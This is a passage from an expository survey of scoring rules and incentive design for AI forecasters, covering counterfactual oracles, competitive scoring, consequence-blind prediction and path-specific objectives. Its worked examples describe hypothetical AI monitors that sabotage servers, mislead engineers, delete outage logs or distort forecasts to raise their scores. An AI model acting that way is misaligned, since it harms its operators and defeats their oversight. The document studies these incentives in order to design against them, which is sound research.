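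*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids the lottery by having experts forecast a private clue that the decision maker holds about one of the options, such as an early test result, and scoring them against that clue instead of the outcome. Their pay no longer depends on the choice, so the decision maker can take the best option. In the paper's simulations, with two options and clues that were right two times in three, agents trained this way performed about as well as a statistician who had all the clues. The method needs a clue that the experts can't see or touch. A reporter that could tamper with the clue could again improve its score by influencing the measurement.

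### Paying for the result

Another remedy is to give the forecaster a share in whatever the decision maker wants. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study a firm that asks an expert for a recommendation and a forecast. They show that a quadratic accuracy score can strongly favor a bad recommendation. Suppose the best course could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, and another course is certain to lead to one bad outcome. An expert who forecasts honestly scores 0.1 for recommending the first and 1 for recommending the second. If the expert instead owns shares in the firm's project, the recommendation that is best for the firm also earns the expert the most.

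But the firm learns less when it pays the expert in shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a score that never rewards a bad recommendation can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest only about the recommended option's expected value to the firm, not about the spread of its results or the chance of a particular disaster.

Boeken and colleagues recover some of this by adding a small accuracy bonus. If the best option beats every other by more than some known margin, a bonus smaller than that margin gives the forecaster no incentive to recommend a worse one. The restart is 25 percentage points better than the new disk, and the table's third remedy uses a bonus of at most 0.2. The engineers need to know that margin in advance, which is difficult because they are consulting the forecaster precisely because they don't know how good the options are.

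The engineers also have to write down what they want. Hudson considers this the main objection, along with the danger that an outcome could change the decision maker's values or the ability to report them. The more basic difficulty for a rule against influence is that a monitor that earns a point for every cure is rewarded for influencing the outcome, and will do so by any route open to it. The score rewards influence the engineers like, but only as long as "a cure" means a working server and not a log entry that records one.

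### Paying only for avoidable error

A forecaster can lower its expected Brier loss by manipulating the outcome, because that loss includes the uncertainty left in the outcome as well as the report's squared error. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the error, which they call the *performative divergence*. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, it is (p − f(p))². This is zero for a correct report and positive for any other, so a forecaster who minimises it will be honest wherever a correct report exists. This doesn't require forecast-invariance, so the method can be used for the bank.

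For that bank, with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the divergence is

(p − 0.1 − 0.8p)² = 0.04(p − 0.5)².

The honest report of 50% now scores best, and reports of 0 and 1, which scored best under the Brier score, score worst, with a penalty of 0.01. But the honest report raises the chance of a run on the bank to 50%, compared with 10% if the forecaster reports 0.

A score that makes an AI system report honestly can also increase its influence on what it measures. In the newspaper's bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each correct and have a divergence of zero, so the score doesn't favor a forecast that probably saves the bank over one that probably ruins it. When the monitor's only correct report is "100%", because the engineers respond to it by shutting the server down, divergence rewards the monitor for causing the shutdown.

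Combining the two ideas helps. If the monitor gives separate forecasts for moving the traffic, going home and shutting the server down, honest answers have zero divergence whichever option the engineers choose, so the monitor neither gains nor loses by steering them. In the example of the restart and the disk, the truth and the lie both have zero divergence, because the lie is about an option that nobody tests. This tie is weak protection, since any slight preference for one outcome would break it.

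There is also a practical problem, which is that nobody observes f(p). The scorer has to estimate it from several cases that received the same forecast. If a share p̂ of n such cases ended in a run, Boeken and colleagues use

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The second term removes the part of the gap that comes from chance. With as few as two cases, the formula gives exactly the right answer on average, so a forecaster who maximises the expected score does best by reporting honestly. But individual scores are very noisy. With two banks and a correct forecast of 50%, the formula gives −0.25 if one bank has a run, and +0.25 if both or neither do. With 36 banks its typical error is still about 0.01, as large as the whole penalty for reporting 0 or 1. A one-off forecast about one bank in one week can't be scored this way.

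Scoring by divergence still leaves some reason to interfere. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether banks of a certain kind have a 30% or a 70% chance of a run. It reports 50% and expects a divergence of 0.04. If it could push the chance to a figure it knew, for example by selling shares, it could report that figure and expect a divergence of zero. The score therefore still rewards the forecaster for making the chance of a run better known to itself, though it no longer rewards making runs more or less certain.

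### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy uses two or more forecasters and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If all of them have the same information, steering the engineers towards an easier question raises every forecaster's score equally, so the subtraction cancels the gain. The method doesn't require a lottery, a statement of what the decision maker values or an estimate of f(p).

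The engineers also need a way to combine conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, they take the most favorable forecast for each option and choose the option that looks best on those figures. Suppose two monitors both tell the lie about the restart. The engineers replace the disk and both monitors score zero. This joint lie isn't stable, because either monitor can do better by telling the truth. The engineers then use its 50% forecast for the restart and restart the machine, and the honest monitor beats its rival by 0.09. Hudson proves that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, and that the engineers take the best option in every equilibrium. Forecasts for the options they reject may still be inaccurate, but only within a limit.

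A second theorem shows that, among scores that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores of this form can achieve this for every possible set of preferences. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated decision maker chose an action based on the networks' forecasts. Training deliberately accounted for how each forecast changed the decision, a condition that should produce manipulation, and it did in the networks with ordinary training. These networks became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's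 results stopped improving. When networks competed with a copy of themselves, both their accuracy across all the actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competing with an exact copy reduced the manipulation about as much as removing the incentive from training did. Competing with a slightly different version reduced it faster and by more, perhaps because small disagreements gave the more accurate version an incentive to get its option chosen. These results are encouraging, but they come from a toy world where the decision maker follows a fixed formula and nothing exists outside the eight actions.

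The method depends heavily on the assumption that forecasters share the same information. In the hiring example, B's chance might instead be 75%, which both forecasters estimate correctly, while A's is 70%, which our forecaster estimates correctly but the rival puts at 60%. If our forecaster is honest, the manager hires B and both score zero. If it reports 76% for A, the manager hires A. Our forecaster's squared error is then 0.0036 and the rival's is 0.01, so our forecaster scores 0.0064 by lying and the manager gets the worse developer. Hudson recognises that the theory needs extending to unequal information. The experiments with slightly different networks suggest that small differences do little damage, but they don't test a forecaster that has important information its rival lacks.

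A reader of *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson's forum post on the work, asked whether competing forecasters might try to make the world harder to predict. The reply was that the scores prevent this too. That must be right when the forecasters have equal information, because added confusion hurts all their scores equally, but a forecaster would benefit from confusion that only it understood.

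### Forecasters who can also act

Only the forecaster knows its own plans. Suppose two monitors compete, the server has a 5% chance of failing, and one of them can crash it. That monitor reports that failure is certain, crashes the server and beats its honest rival, which reported 5%, by 0.95², or about 0.90. Competition therefore leaves a large reward for sabotage, even though it removes the reward for steering the engineers. Conditional forecasts don't help either, because the monitor can crash the server without influencing anyone who reads its forecast.

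Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied this problem in prediction markets. A market on terrorist attacks may give someone a reason to commit one, and a company's internal market on whether a product will ship may give an employee a reason to delay it. Shi et al. call a payment scheme *principal-aligned* if it never rewards an action that harms the person who runs it (the *principal*), and work out which proper scoring rules have this property.

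For a single forecaster of bank runs, one such rule is the Brier score plus one point whenever no run occurs. A forecaster that reports a probability p of a run receives 1 − p² if there is no run and −(1 − p)² if there is one. The score without a run is never lower, so after reporting, the forecaster can't raise its score by causing a run. Like the earlier bonus for runs, the extra point leaves the score strictly proper.

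This protection is expensive. Shi and colleagues prove that with n participants, a principal-aligned scheme must in the worst case pay out on the order of n times as much as one that isn't. In an ordinary market of this type, as Chen and colleagues explain, each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the previous one. The intermediate scores cancel when these payments are added up, so the organiser's total payout doesn't grow with the number of traders. Payments that discourage harm don't cancel, because every participant who could cause harm needs a stake in the good outcome.

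An aligned scheme does not produce honest public forecasts either. At the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the rule with the extra point has an expected payment of 0.8 for a report of 0 and 0.25 for the honest report of 50%. The forecaster will therefore tell depositors that a run is impossible, when the true chance after that announcement is 10%. Many regulators might accept a false forecast that makes a run less likely, but the rule is still rewarding the forecaster for influencing the outcome.

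Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, studied how traders behave when nobody has aligned them. In their model, Alice and Bob each have some private information and one vote, 0 or 1. The market pays according to the average of the two votes. The price starts at 0.5, Alice trades first, Bob may or may not trade after her, and then both vote.

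If Alice has raised the price, she will always vote 1, because she profits from a higher average vote. Bob then has two ways to profit. He can push the price to 1 and also vote 1, or he can push it back to 0.5 and vote 0, which leaves Alice with a loss. Under a quadratic score, the two options are equally profitable for Bob if Alice stops at 0.75, and the second is more profitable if she goes higher. So if she expects Bob to trade, she sets the price at 0.75 (or 0.25, if she is betting on votes of 0). When she sets it at 0.75, Bob pushes it to 1 and they both vote 1. Alice makes 0.1875 and Bob makes 0.0625, for a total profit of 0.25.

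In this case, Bob's vote doesn't depend on what he privately knows. Yet the final price equals the outcome exactly, so the market scores perfectly on accuracy. Alice's price is an honest estimate of the result only if Bob is very unlikely to trade. In one case that Chakraborty and Das work out, he has to stay out of the market more than about 95% of the time. They chose two powerful voters as a worst case, and we can learn little from the model about a national election, where one trader's vote hardly matters.

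The model also assumes that the two votes take equal effort. Di, Dimitrov and He study two traders whose possible actions outside the market take different amounts of effort, such as working hard on a project or idling. They find that the market does reward honest trading if the difference in effort lies within a certain range. A forecaster's incentive to interfere therefore depends partly on how much effort interference takes, which the person who designs the score may not control.

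All these schemes also assume that the forecaster cares only about the score. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, drop that assumption. Their example is a city that consults experts about flood risk before deciding how much to spend on barriers, when some of the experts own property that the barriers would devalue. They prove that no finite budget for accuracy payments removes the distortion completely. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case distortion of the city's spending is at least

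(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n),

where γ is the total size of the experts' outside interests, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ is how steeply spending rises with the reported risk, and n is the number of experts. Doubling the budget halves the bound. Making the decision twice as responsive to the forecasts quadruples it, so the forecasts that matter most are also the hardest to protect.

Bribes are easier to deal with because somebody has to pay for them. If the budget is large enough compared with what a construction company would gain from a bigger barrier, bribing the experts costs the company more than it is worth, and the city can get exactly the decision that honest forecasts would have produced. No budget is large enough to guarantee this when an expert already owns the land.

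## Reporting what would happen if nobody read the report

Most of the scores considered so far depend on events that the forecast's readers may have helped to cause. An alternative is to score the forecaster only when nobody has read its forecast. A question-answering AI system that works this way is called a *counterfactual oracle*. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed it for the pessimistic case of an arbitrarily intelligent system that can always find an answer that would persuade its operators to release it. The same design works for more ordinary systems, such as the bank forecaster.

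### Scoring only the hidden answers

Each question goes through four steps:

1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity, and the oracle stores its answer where nobody can see it.
2. A random draw decides, with some small probability, that this occasion is an *erasure*.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule S.

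Let E be the erasure, and let I_E be 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't. For a yes-or-no event Y and a reported probability p, the reward is

R = I_E × S(Y, p),

and its expected value is P(E) times the expected score given E. The answer can't change P(E), so the oracle does best by maximising its score on the hidden occasions. Nobody reads p on those occasions, so P(Y = 1 | E, p) is the same for every p. McCarthy's assumption that the forecaster has no influence therefore holds wherever the score counts, and the best report is the honest one, p = P(Y = 1 | E).

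Take the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, and assume that depositors who see no forecast behave as they would after a forecast of 0. An unread week then carries a 10% chance of a run. If one week in twenty is an erasure, the expected Brier score is

−0.05 × [0.09 + (p − 0.1)²],

which is highest at p = 0.1. A report of 100%, which tied for best when every forecast was public, now has ten times the expected loss of the honest answer. In the other nineteen weeks people read the 10%, and the chance of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

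### What the bank gains and loses

The oracle can no longer raise its score by steering depositors. It also has only one best answer, even at the newspaper's bank, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. It still has an answer when no public forecast could be correct, as with the server monitor. The monitor reports the 30% risk of an unwatched server, and the engineers, who move the traffic at any reported risk of 20% or more, reduce the risk to 5%. If the monitor reports "failure certain" instead, its expected score in a hidden hour is −0.7, against −0.21 for reporting 30%. So the design permits the useful alarm and removes the reward for provoking a shutdown, which a ban on all effects could not do.

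Forecasts made this way can be wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, each company earns between 0 and 25. If people see it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Under the experiment's formula it couldn't, because each published forecast is too low by 30% of what the company would have earned if nobody had seen it.

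Whether this matters depends on who is asking. A regulator who wants to know how the bank would fare without the forecast needs the 10%, while a depositor deciding what to do after everyone else has read the newspaper needs the 18%. Printing a correction doesn't help, because publishing 18% raises the chance of a run to 24.4%, and each further correction raises it again, towards 50%.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the whole approach on these grounds. Anyone who asks the question already expects to read the answer, so an answer that assumes otherwise "describes the wrong world". Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range from the probability if nobody reads the report to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach. In the bank example, this range is 10% to 50%. The range is set by a rule fixed in advance, so the system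 has nothing to choose. If depositors settle on any figure inside the range, the chance of a run also falls inside it. The result assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of a run, and that a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the single figures within it. This is a good answer to the complaint about accuracy, but 40 percentage points is a wide range for someone deciding whether to move their savings.

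### Erasure as a way of training

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) describes the design in ordinary machine-learning terms. An erasure is a live question chosen at random as a training example, and the system learns only from those examples.

Using old records might take less effort, and the system's answers didn't influence them either, but they may describe banks or servers unlike today's. Christiano points out in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that drawing the training cases at random after the system has answered avoids this problem. If the system can't predict the draw, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the cases people rely on.

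The drawback is that the operators ignore some good warnings. If the monitor's alarm stays hidden in one dangerous hour out of twenty, the average risk of failure in dangerous hours rises from 5% to 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%. That may be acceptable for a server, but a hospital would find it much harder to hide one in twenty warnings about its patients.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the model that the system uses for planning. The system works out what would happen if nobody read its answer, so people can read every answer, but then no real case tests its claims about unread ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also suggests asking the system to answer as if its output were deleted immediately. It warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the system's training data, any probability can pass as valid. Real erasures,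 however rare, put some unread cases into the data. The same paper suggests using a second copy of the system to estimate whether revealing the answer would do harm, without changing the answer itself.

Erasure prevents the monitor from influencing the server only through its report, so a monitor that can crash the server in some other way still benefits from doing so during a hidden hour. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can only answer and can't manipulate the automatic scorer. Dai at first thought that a scorer that only compares two numbers would be safe from tampering, but changed position after a reader objected that the score depends on a physical system the oracle might affect.

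### Measuring the gap, and banning other routes

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a plain predictor with no reward that receives a special message whenever an erasure occurs. It can forecast an outcome twice, once with the message and once without it. Armstrong suggests that the difference between the two forecasts shows how manipulative the prediction could be.

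At the bank, the prediction with the message is 10%. Without the message, the only prediction that remains correct once published is 50%, so the gap is 40 points. For the bank with three correct forecasts, if silence again works like a forecast of 0, the chance of a run if nobody reads the report is about 8%. The gap is then 2, 52 or 82 points, depending on which of the three forecasts the predictor finds.

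This gap is a useful number, but it also includes welcome influence, such as the effect of the monitor's alarm. It can also be small when large effects cancel, as when a forecast scares small depositors into withdrawing their money and persuades a rich one to put money in. Identifying manipulation therefore requires some further test.

Armstrong also extends the method from hidden answers to any list of banned routes. Let B be the variable through which influence is forbidden, a the act under consideration and â a default act. The system picks the a that maximises

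Σ_β P(B = β | â) × E[S | B = β, a].

The formula scores each act as if the banned variable, B, behaved as it does after the default act, while everything else responds to the act being scored. For the counterfactual oracle, B is whether people read the answer.

A ban can be narrower. Suppose the firm bans influence through the engineers' decision to shut the server down but permits influence through moving the traffic. The default is silence, after which nobody shuts the server down. If the monitor reports "failure certain", the engineers shut the server down 99 times in 100. The other time they move the traffic, and the server has a 5% chance of failing. Scored on the real outcomes, this report has an expected Brier score of −0.0095, which is better than the −0.0475 for an alarm with an honest forecast of 5%. The formula removes this incentive to mislead the engineers by assuming no shutdowns.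 "Failure certain" then scores −0.95, while the honest alarm still scores −0.0475.

The calculation depends on that one case in a hundred. Armstrong requires every value of B that is possible after the default to be possible after any other act, because otherwise there is nothing to average. The rare case also has to be typical. Engineers who disregard "failure certain" may have done so because they had just inspected the server and found it sound. (The *path-specific objectives* discussed in the next section build on the same idea, counting only effects that travel along permitted routes.)

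### Blindness to consequences

An oracle could predict what would happen if nobody read its report and still choose its answer based on the effects in the real world, where people do read it. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, therefore call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it chooses its answer while ignoring any relation between its prediction and the world it is predicting.

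They illustrate the difference with a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may pick the answer that will impress their friends. In the same way, a bank forecaster might make a counterfactual prediction about a week without forecasts and still shade the figure because of what depositors will do when they read it. The reverse case is a forecaster that predicts the real week, including a newspaper forecast that depositors will read, without recognising that it is writing that forecast. It may model a copy of itself that models another copy, and so end at a fixed point, though it didn't pick that point for its effects.

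*Myopia* is a different restriction. A myopic oracle optimises only the accuracy of its current prediction. It need not be blind. The forecaster that reports 100% to push a bank into a predictable run may be myopic, because the run improves this week's score. A blind oracle does have to be myopic, since ignoring all consequences includes ignoring those for later questions. A counterfactual oracle may lack myopia. If it maximises its total accuracy over the years, it can distort today's answer so that people ask it more and easier questions.

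Another kind of influence doesn't involve causing anything. Suppose the newspaper runs a fresh copy of the same system each day, and each copy aims only to make its own forecast accurate. Tuesday's copy gains nothing by making Wednesday's question easier. But it might reason that identical copies make identical choices, so its decision to help is evidence that Monday's copy made Tuesday's question easier. This is *acausal* reasoning, and Hudson and Treutlein warn that it can undo the protection that myopia offers. A purely *causal* reasoner considers only what its own answer brings about, so it would ignore the argument about copies, but it could still cause a bank run. To be blind to its influence, a system must ignore both the effects of its answer and what that answer implies about the choices of other copies.

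A developer can't easily tell which of these systems they have trained. If the records come from before the system existed, a blind forecaster and a scheming one can fit them equally well. Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to hope for a blind forecaster because it is simpler. Both forecasters have to estimate the true probabilities, but only the scheming one also has to work out what to report instead. Still, they think full blindness is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely.

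A comment under Dai's post describes a training algorithm that can easily select for foresight, even though each update depends only on the current question. The algorithm keeps a model unchanged after each success and scrambles it completely after each failure. Over a long run, the models that survive are those that keep succeeding, including any that arrange easy questions for themselves. Ordinary gradient descent has no such mechanism, as Dai and others in the discussion agreed, though one of them thought that farsighted systems might be easier for training to find.

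### How hidden answers leak

An erasure doesn't stop people from wanting the answer. If the newspaper loses this week's forecast, an editor may simply ask again, and Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Suppose that after an erasure the newspaper asks a second oracle, whose answer gets through nineteen times in twenty. The second oracle reports 10%, and the first one, looking ahead, should report

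0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.176.

If the newspaper keeps asking identical oracles until it gets an answer that isn't erased, each oracle must report the probability that would result from publishing its own figure. They all report 50%, and the erasures make no difference.

Rewording the question has the same effect. So does asking a related question, such as whether the bank's shares will halve by Friday, if the answer lets readers work out the hidden one. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to ask such questions, since they presumably want to know all the answers, and point out that the system would then be learning from outcomes its predictions had influenced. An erasure therefore has to cover every question on the topic until the outcome is known. Somebody has to decide which questions those are, and each blackout withholds more information.

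The same problem arises when other people use oracles too. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will see its own prediction but everyone will see the other's. Suppose the bank's town has two newspapers, and readers who miss one forecast rely entirely on the other. If each oracle assumes the other's forecast will appear, their reports are consistent only when both are 50%. Random erasures at both newspapers hardly help. If each newspaper independently erases its forecast one week in twenty, both oracles report p = 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.8p, or about 42%.

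The newspapers can avoid this by using the same random draw. If both hide their forecasts in the same weeks, each oracle learns from weeks with no published forecast, and both report 10%. This requires competitors to cooperate, and it can fail if one popular forecaster keeps publishing in those weeks. It also leaves the town without forecasts one week in twenty, when a leaked forecast would be unusually valuable.

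A developer might instead ask what would happen if the oracle didn't exist. But people in that imagined world would still want forecasts, so they might build a replacement, and the oracle would have to predict what the replacement says. Hudson and Treutlein describe how this can repeat until it reaches a fixed point. Ruling out every possible oracle stops the repetition, but the oracle would then be describing a very different world, which would be little use to someone planning policy on advanced AI, for example. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to do this either, because no random draw can produce a world without oracles. It's also unclear which worlds would count as having no oracles, since human predictions can affect outcomes too, as when a rumour starts a bank run.

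Their better suggestion is to imagine replacing the oracle's report with one from a simple stand-in that always gives the same probabilities. The oracle predicts what would happen if people read the stand-in's figures instead of its own. The question then no longer refers to the oracle's own answer, and the imagined world stays close to the real one. Someone other than the oracle still has to choose the stand-in.

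### Choosing the default

A newspaper could also print a default report d in the weeks when it hides the real forecast. The oracle's best answer is then f(d), the chance of a bank run when the newspaper prints d. For the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, three candidates for d give very different answers.

| Default report | Oracle's report | Chance of a run once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, which works like a forecast of 0 | 10% | 18% |
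| A fixed prior of 20% | 26% | 30.8% |
| Last week's report, after many weeks | close to 50% | close to 50% |

Substituting last week's report is attractive because readers would hardly notice, but each report then becomes the starting point for the next. Beginning from 10%, the oracle reports 18%, then 24.4%, and reaches about 47% by the twelfth week. As with repeated retraining, it becomes more accurate while the bank becomes less safe, though the score never rewards it for this. An oracle that isn't myopic can also influence later weeks, because this week's answer sets next week's default.

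A fixed prior can't drift or be moved in this way, but it can become outdated. Readers who learn that the figure never changes will also stop reading it, and reporting the default will then be the same as reporting nothing.

Silence is the usual baseline. Heitzig's range starts from what happens if the oracle refuses to answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also measure harm against silence in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which describes a system whose training is meant never to reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The system withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), too far above what they would be if it stayed silent. If the harm is a run on the bank, publishing a forecast of 10% raises the log-odds by about 0.7 and publishing one of 50% raises them by about 2.2, so a threshold of 1 would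 allow the first forecast and block the second.

But people can interpret a missing report in different ways. The server's engineers assume all is well and go home. Suppose the firm instead marks each hidden hour with a notice that the monitor is off. The engineers then inspect the server themselves, so the risk in those hours is only 12%, and the monitor learns to report 12%. In an ordinary hour, the engineers read that figure and go home because it is below the 20% at which they move the traffic. With nobody inspecting the server, the risk is 30%.

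## Removing the incentive to control the measured quantity

Hiding a forecast from its readers does not stop a monitor from crashing the server. A more general remedy can cover every route at once. The designer diagrams all the ways the reporter could raise its score, marks the forbidden ones, and rewards the reporter as if those were unavailable.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The drawing is a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph with three kinds of node. A *decision node* stands for what the system chooses, a *utility node* for the reward it gets, and *chance nodes* for everything else. For the server monitor, the decision D consists of an act and a report, the chance node Y is whether the server fails, and the utility U is the score. One arrow runs directly from D to U because the scoring formula uses the report. Another runs from D to Y because the monitor can send commands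 to the server, and a third runs from Y to U because the score also depends on whether the server fails.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*, a reason to influence a variable because doing so raises the system's objective. Let X_d be the value that a variable X would have taken if the system had decided d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility when the system makes its usual decision but X behaves as if the decision had been d. Given what the system observes, o, the incentive exists on X if every optimal policy π* has

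E_{π*}[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_{π*}[U | o]

for some alternative d. In other words, the system would earn a different amount if its decision had a different effect on X and the same effect on everything else.

There is a simple graphical test. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from D through X to a utility node. Without such a path, no choice of probabilities or payoffs can create the incentive. With one, some choice can, though the actual numbers may not. (Intention, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines it, requires the same kind of path.)

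A system that forecasts tomorrow's rain would score better if it could make rain certain, but it has no incentive to do so because the causal diagram has no arrow from its decision to the weather. McCarthy's assumption amounts to leaving that arrow out. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain why the definition of an incentive has to include the system's abilities. Under an earlier definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even though it has no means of doing so.

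If the reporter can affect Y, an accuracy score completes the path D → Y → U. For the Brier score, we can also show that the incentive is really there. When the monitor reports f and the chance of an outage is q, the expected loss is

f² + q(1 − 2f),

which changes with q unless f is exactly ½. A monitor that can change q by its acts has at least one option other than ½, and any such option allows a lower loss than ½ does. Its best report is therefore never ½, and the incentive always exists. The report route has an odd exception. At a bank with f(p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, the best report is exactly 50%, where the loss is 0.25 whatever the depositors do.

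### A monitor that gains more from sabotage than from repair

Another hypothetical server fails in 20% of hours if the monitor leaves it alone. A reboot lowers the risk of an outage to 2%, and a command that overloads the server raises it to 100%. In each case the monitor reports the risk that results from its action.

| What the monitor does | Report | Expected loss on the real outcome | Expected loss if Y behaves as if the monitor had left the server alone |
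|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the server alone | 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Reboots it | 2% | 0.0196 | 0.1924 |
| Crashes it | 100% | 0 | 0.8 |

Rewarding the monitor for accuracy favours causing the crash over rebooting, and rebooting over doing nothing. Rebooting beats doing nothing only because a 2% risk leaves less uncertainty than a 20% risk. If a reboot would lower the risk at a worse server from 95% to 40%, the monitor would not reboot it, because its expected loss is 0.0475 without the reboot and 0.24 with it.

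The last column applies the definition of the incentive. The monitor's best decision is to crash the server and report 100%. If the report stays the same but the server behaves as if nobody had touched it, the loss rises from 0 to 0.8. If the monitor can only reboot the server, the same change raises its loss from 0.0196 to 0.1924. So the incentive can favour repair or sabotage, and the diagram is the same in both cases.

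Whether a system has an incentive to control the measured quantity can also depend on other decisions. Suppose a fixed program writes the report and always gives 20%. The expected loss is then 0.04 + 0.6q, and a monitor that controls only the commands minimizes it by rebooting. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates the general point with a two-digit combination lock, where someone who gets the first digit wrong has no reason to enter the second correctly. The graphical test can still rule out an incentive for a system that makes several decisions. The designer treats all but one of the decisions as chance nodes and looks for a path from the remaining decision.

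### Cutting the forbidden routes

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both *subtle*, meaning it's hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Examples include a person's political beliefs and the price of a share, since moving the price on purpose may be illegal market manipulation. The mechanism that computes the system's own reward is also delicate, because a system that alters it may escape any penalty for doing so. A variable can also be off limits because of the system's role, just as a judge has to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

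Their remedy is a *path-specific objective*. The designer deletes the arrows through which the decision reaches the delicate variable Z. As in Armstrong's formula for banned routes, Z then takes the value it would have had after a default act ā, while everything else responds to the act a that the system is considering. The objective is the utility in this altered model,

U_{a, Z_ā}.

No path now leads from the decision to Z, so by the graphical test the system has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

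For the monitor, Z is the outage Y and the default is to leave the server alone. The expected loss of a report f is then

(f − 0.2)² + 0.16,

whatever the monitor does to the server. Reporting 20% is best, and "failure certain" after a crash has a loss of 0.8.

The monitor no longer gains by crashing the server, but it doesn't gain by repairing it either. All three acts tie at 0.16 as long as the report is 20%. Since everyone at the firm wants fewer outages, the firm can add a separate reward for every hour without one. This restores an incentive to influence Y, but only in the direction the firm wants. The monitor will then reboot the server, which lowers the risk to 2%, but still report 20%. The firm can correct this by making the reboot the default, so that the best report becomes 2%. It would also have to cut the arrow from the monitor's commands to the log, or the monitor could earn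 the extra reward by deleting the record of an outage.

A pure forecaster, which can only publish a number, can influence Y only through the report route, D → H → Y. At the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, cutting that route with silence as the default gives an expected loss of (p − 0.1)² + 0.09. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle has the same expected loss in a week when nobody reads its forecast, and Carey counts their design as an instance of the same remedy. Erasing the forecast lets the designer observe Y under the default directly. The firm could do something similar with commands by blocking them in randomly chosen hours and scoring the monitor only on those hours.

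The default must not depend on the system's own behaviour. Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) describes an earlier version that holds the forbidden variable to the distribution that the system's chosen behaviour produces. If a monitor always crashed the server, outages would be certain under that distribution. Predicting certain failure would then have a loss of zero, and no other decision could improve on it.

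A system with a path-specific objective can still respond to the state of the delicate variable. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective that uses the person's current position as the default takes the long way. If it acts at random one time in ten and pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short way. Similarly, a monitor with the same kind of default would report a crash that had already happened, even though it had no incentive to cause one.

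Designers can also limit how far into the future the incentive extends. *MONA* (2025) applies the same graphical test to a training method in which a system chooses each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Such a system has a control incentive over the state that its action produces, but not over any later state or reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates a control incentive over all of them. A monitor trained with this method would have no reason to crash the server now to make forecasts easier later in the day. It would still have a reason to crash the server to make the current forecast easier, if the outcome arrives within the same step.

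### Testing the idea on a recommender

A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a forum post by Armstrong and Gorman, gives a small example of how removing the incentive changes behaviour. A recommender chooses five posts to show a user in sequence, and the user leaves the site after ignoring one. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on a cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but clicking on a panda post makes them interested enough to click on every later one. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get about 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. If the objective leaves out the change in the user's interests, the calculated average for five panda posts falls to 0.66, and the recommender shows cats.

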